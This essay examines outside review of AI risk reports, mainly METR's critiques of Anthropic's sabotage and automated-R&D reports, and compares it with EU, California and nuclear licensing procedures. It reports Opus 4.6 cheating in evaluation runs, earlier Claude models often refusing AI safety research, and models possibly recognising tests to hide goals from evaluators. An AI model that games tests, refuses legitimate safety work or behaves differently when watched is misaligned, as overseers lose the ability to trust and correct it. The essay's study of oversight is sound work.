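Its first review was of a report on sabotage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and relied mainly on three claims:

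- Opus 4 is unreliable at long and complex tasks.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning when it takes on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic applied these claims to nine ways in which sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the data used to train its successors.

### What METR was shown

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal review team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. It then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how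 accurate the company's monitors were and whether any employee had reported a problem with the report.

One of these follow-up questions exposed a mistake. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic reads that text for signs of bad intentions. The text is less useful if training has put pressure on the model not to reveal them. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic (2025) blamed internal miscommunications, which it said had become clear only because of METR's questions. It revised parts of the report, and says that working with METR helped speed up changes to its training practices.

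METR had found a reason to put less trust in what Opus 4 wrote (an undercutting defeater), but it hadn't shown that the model was hiding anything.

METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its training had scaled up from one model to the next. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but spoke to only one before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. If one in five relevant employees had known of an error, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing it, and ten interviews would have had about an 11% chance.

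METR calls an issue significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't affect the report's main conclusion, and critical if it probably affects that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version has three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues in the draft. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was low.

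When Anthropic (2025) announced the report, it wrote that the report's authors largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. The announcement doesn't identify the concerns they did not endorse, so readers can't tell which of METR's remaining objections Anthropic disputes and which it had no time to address.

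### A model that may recognise its tests

One of the three significant issues was that Opus 4, like the email assistant, might recognise when it was being tested. Much of Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals came from simulated situations.

In its report, Anthropic responded to the objection that Opus 4 might be misleading its testers. To do that, the model would have to recognise tests reliably enough never to slip up in hundreds of simulated settings, and never mention this in its reasoning. Anthropic thought this unlikely, given its claim that the model couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Opus 4 also showed clear signs of knowing it was in a test in about 5% of the conversations produced by one automated testing tool. Anthropic saw no significant change in its behaviour in those conversations.

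METR objected that recognising a test may not be a complex task. A model could learn to do it in training without reasoning about it, so there would be no reasoning to hide, and Anthropic's claim about complex tasks wouldn't apply. The 5% figure doesn't help much either, because it counts only conversations in which the model wrote something that showed it had recognised the test.

METR still thought the problem was unlikely to matter for Opus 4, because earlier models had not caused such trouble and Opus 4's abilities were very limited. In effect, it accepted some remaining doubt and recorded why. That reasoning gets weaker as models become more capable.

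Late in METR's review, Anthropic noticed warning signs in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were more aware of being tested. Anthropic said its report did not straightforwardly apply to them. It had also tried filters to remove unrealistic scenarios from its tests, but expected they would need more work.

The objection came up again in early 2026, when Anthropic wrote a similar report, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the section on evaluation awareness and realism, Anthropic now relied partly on new scenarios that its tools generated for each run and could adapt when the model did something surprising. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that a new scenario can still look artificial. The reviewers thought they would learn little from the results until Anthropic investigated how often the model recognised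 a test and how this affected its behaviour.

METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It hadn't checked the two models in the same way, however. None of this showed that a model had a dangerous hidden goal, but it suggested the tests could be missing other problems.

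METR asked more than two dozen questions during this review, and Anthropic's answers resolved several of its doubts. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, but kept the objection about recognising tests. METR rated its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests as "Uncertain", whereas it had mostly agreed with the closest claims about Opus 4. METR (2026) also published its review of the version it had first received, and recommends that readers use that review, which lets them see the argument before the reviewers helped to improve it.

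METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is real evidence, but it isn't available before a release, and it is weak evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic had considered this possibility in its first report and thought it would take implausibly strong awareness and complex reasoning for a model like Opus 4, but that reason also gets weaker as models improve.

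### A survey of 16 employees

METR was most critical of a different argument. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the tests it used to assess this risk had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

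| | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists many objections to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results in one direction. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think there had been strong pressure.

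Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. METR thought this might have influenced some of them. METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

METR also thought even a perfect survey wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic had asked about full automation. An AI that did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results could speed up AI progress enormously, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

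Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the point from its updated review, but the objections to the survey itself remained.

METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field, and because there were no credible reports of the model doing so after months of public use.

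METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic's argument had failed by the standard for safety cases, which presumes that a system is unsafe. But Anthropic hadn't made the release of Opus 4.6 depend on METR's verdict, and the model stayed in use.

### Who controls the review

Anthropic sets the terms of these reviews in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which it has revised many times. The company chooses its own reviewers after consulting its board. Since April 2026 it has also needed the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

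Under the policy, Anthropic won't use an organisation with a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and their managers can't have one either, and they can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with an Anthropic employee. Reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. METR seems to meet these conditions. Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes it in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* as an independent nonprofit with no financial relationship to the company. But a reviewer who needs access to confidential information still has a reason not to upset the company that provides it.

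Anthropic decides what to redact, and the reviewers publicly judge whether those decisions were reasonable. METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and considered most of them justified. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside, and that another redaction needed a more accurate label.

The policy lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. In practice the terms have been stricter. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews but didn't use it, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published.

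METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies couldn't veto the report's publication, but they could withdraw without the public being told. If a fifth company had taken part and then withdrawn, readers would have no way of knowing.

Anthropic has to get an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model able to roughly double the pace of AI progress and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether the second is met. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report.

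Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and a negative review doesn't by itself stop them from going ahead. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would pose much of the risk anyway. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so the executives may have decided before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

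The company also has an internal review team, Alignment Stress-Testing. Bowman says that for the first report the team had access to all the authors' information, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. An internal team can look at more evidence than METR and doesn't need to negotiate for it, but its members work for the company whose argument they are judging and may share its mistaken beliefs. Only an outsider's questions exposed the miscommunication about training, perhaps because people inside the company thought they already knew the answer.

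### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could have read the records of how Anthropic trained Opus 4, instead of sending a checklist and relying on the answers. They could also have talked to ten employees much more easily. But people who work beside a team for a year may start to think like it, and better access doesn't give them a say in whether a model is released. If the chief executive can overrule their objections, their main power is to make those objections public, so their value depends heavily on whether the company can veto what they publish.

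METR reviewed Opus 4.6 when people were already using it. OpenAI addresses this timing problem by preparing safety cases before some training runs, so people can object to a run before the model exists.

Reviewing a safety plan before training would be harder. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research because of its own tests and the model's record in public use. Neither would be available before training, so the written argument would have to be good enough by itself. The developer and the reviewer could make up for the missing evidence by agreeing in advance on results that would stop the training run. For example, they could agree to pause if the partly trained model recognised more than a certain share of its tests as tests.

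### What public authorities can do

The European Union's AI Act gives some outsiders a formal way to raise a technical objection. The European Commission appoints a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI companies. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. It can also send an alert if a model seems capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. Companies that build products on another company's model can file a complaint that the model's developer has broken the rules.

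The Commission decides whether to act on an alert. If it does, it can demand documents, have experts test the model, and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The developer has to answer the Commission but not the panel.

This procedure suits some objections better than others, because it can be hard to present an undercutting objection as a concrete, identifiable risk. Evidence that a model is helping people attack power stations would clearly justify an alert. METR's objections to the staff survey probably wouldn't, because METR thought the risk was very low and only the argument was bad.

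California relies more on publication and on reports from employees. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, the largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they use outside evaluators. As signed, the law doesn't require an independent audit. It protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

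An employee in California therefore has a stronger right to an answer than METR does, at least from inside the company. Someone who isn't an employee and finds a flaw in a published risk assessment can only write about it and hope that the company or the attorney general takes notice.

The UK's AI Security Institute has plenty of technical expertise but no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It tests models by agreement with their developers and publishes research, such as Bowkis and colleagues' critique of automated alignment research. Developers don't have to respond to its findings, but sometimes do. The institute had noticed that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic discussed this finding in its report on Opus 4.6 and said the new model was much better in this respect. METR first considered this claim weak evidence because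 Anthropic hadn't explained the improvement, but dropped the objection when Anthropic explained it privately.

### How nuclear licensing boards hear objections

The United States has a much more developed procedure for objections to nuclear reactors. Since the 1960s, Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards have held hearings on disputed licences. A board normally has one lawyer and two technical experts, such as a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. Board members work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences. Industry fees pay for most of the NRC's budget, but licence applicants can't choose the board members who hear their case.

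People who live near a planned reactor, or have some other direct stake in it, can ask for a hearing. They have to submit their objections in writing, as "contentions". Under the NRC's long-standing rules, each contention has to:

- state the specific issue of law or fact;
- briefly explain the basis for it;
- show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding;
- show that it is material to a finding the NRC has to make;
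- give the supporting facts or expert opinions, with sources;
- identify the disputed parts of the application, or what is missing from it, and show that there is a genuine dispute.

The company and the NRC's staff can answer the objection, and the critic can reply. If the board admits the objection, it considers the evidence and rules in writing. The company has the burden of proof. The board can reject the objection, add conditions to the licence or refuse to authorise it. The losing side can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court.

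In January 1984, a licensing board refused to authorise an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it had lost confidence in the quality checks on some contractors' work. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the licensing board approved the plant later that year, after further hearings on a reinspection programme. An undercutting objection was enough to delay the licence, without proof that anything in the plant would fail, until better evidence answered it.

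METR's objections to the staff survey would probably meet these requirements. METR identifies the claim in dispute and explains what is wrong with the evidence for it, and the objections bear directly on Anthropic's conclusion. The objection that Opus 4.6 may recognise when it is being tested is less likely to meet them. METR itself said that this objection didn't affect the conclusion, so a board might rule that it wasn't material.

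AI review lacks several features of reactor licensing. METR could object in detail only because Anthropic invited it to, whereas a reactor's neighbours can file a contention without the company's permission. Nobody has to answer each of METR's objections publicly, and no independent judge rules on unresolved ones. Most importantly, Anthropic doesn't need a licence or anyone else's approval to release a model.

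One good argument against simply copying the boards is that hearings are slow, while companies release new models every few months. METR's first review took about ten weeks, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 before METR finished it. A hearing that took a year might end with a ruling on a model that nobody used any more. But developers would have a strong incentive to prepare better arguments if they couldn't release a model until the hearing was over.

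A board also needs rules to apply. The NRC has detailed requirements for reactors, but nobody has comparable ones for AI. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment, with no well-established organisations or procedures. A board deciding whether a model's tests were realistic enough would first have to invent the standard, and its judges might know less about the subject than either side.

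Critics of nuclear power object that the rules on contentions keep out people with legitimate concerns, who must produce facts or expert opinions before they can use the hearing process to get documents from the company. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the stricter rules that the NRC adopted in 1989, but lost in court in 1990. The same rules would be even harder on critics of AI companies, which keep much more of their evidence secret. No outsider could have written a contention about the training pressure on Opus 4, because the evidence was in Anthropic's private records.

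Companies could accept a duty to answer reviewers' objections without waiting for a licensing system. Anthropic could publish a reply to each significant issue in a review, saying whether it accepts the objection, rejects it or treats it as a residual doubt, and why. In October 2025, this would have required three replies.
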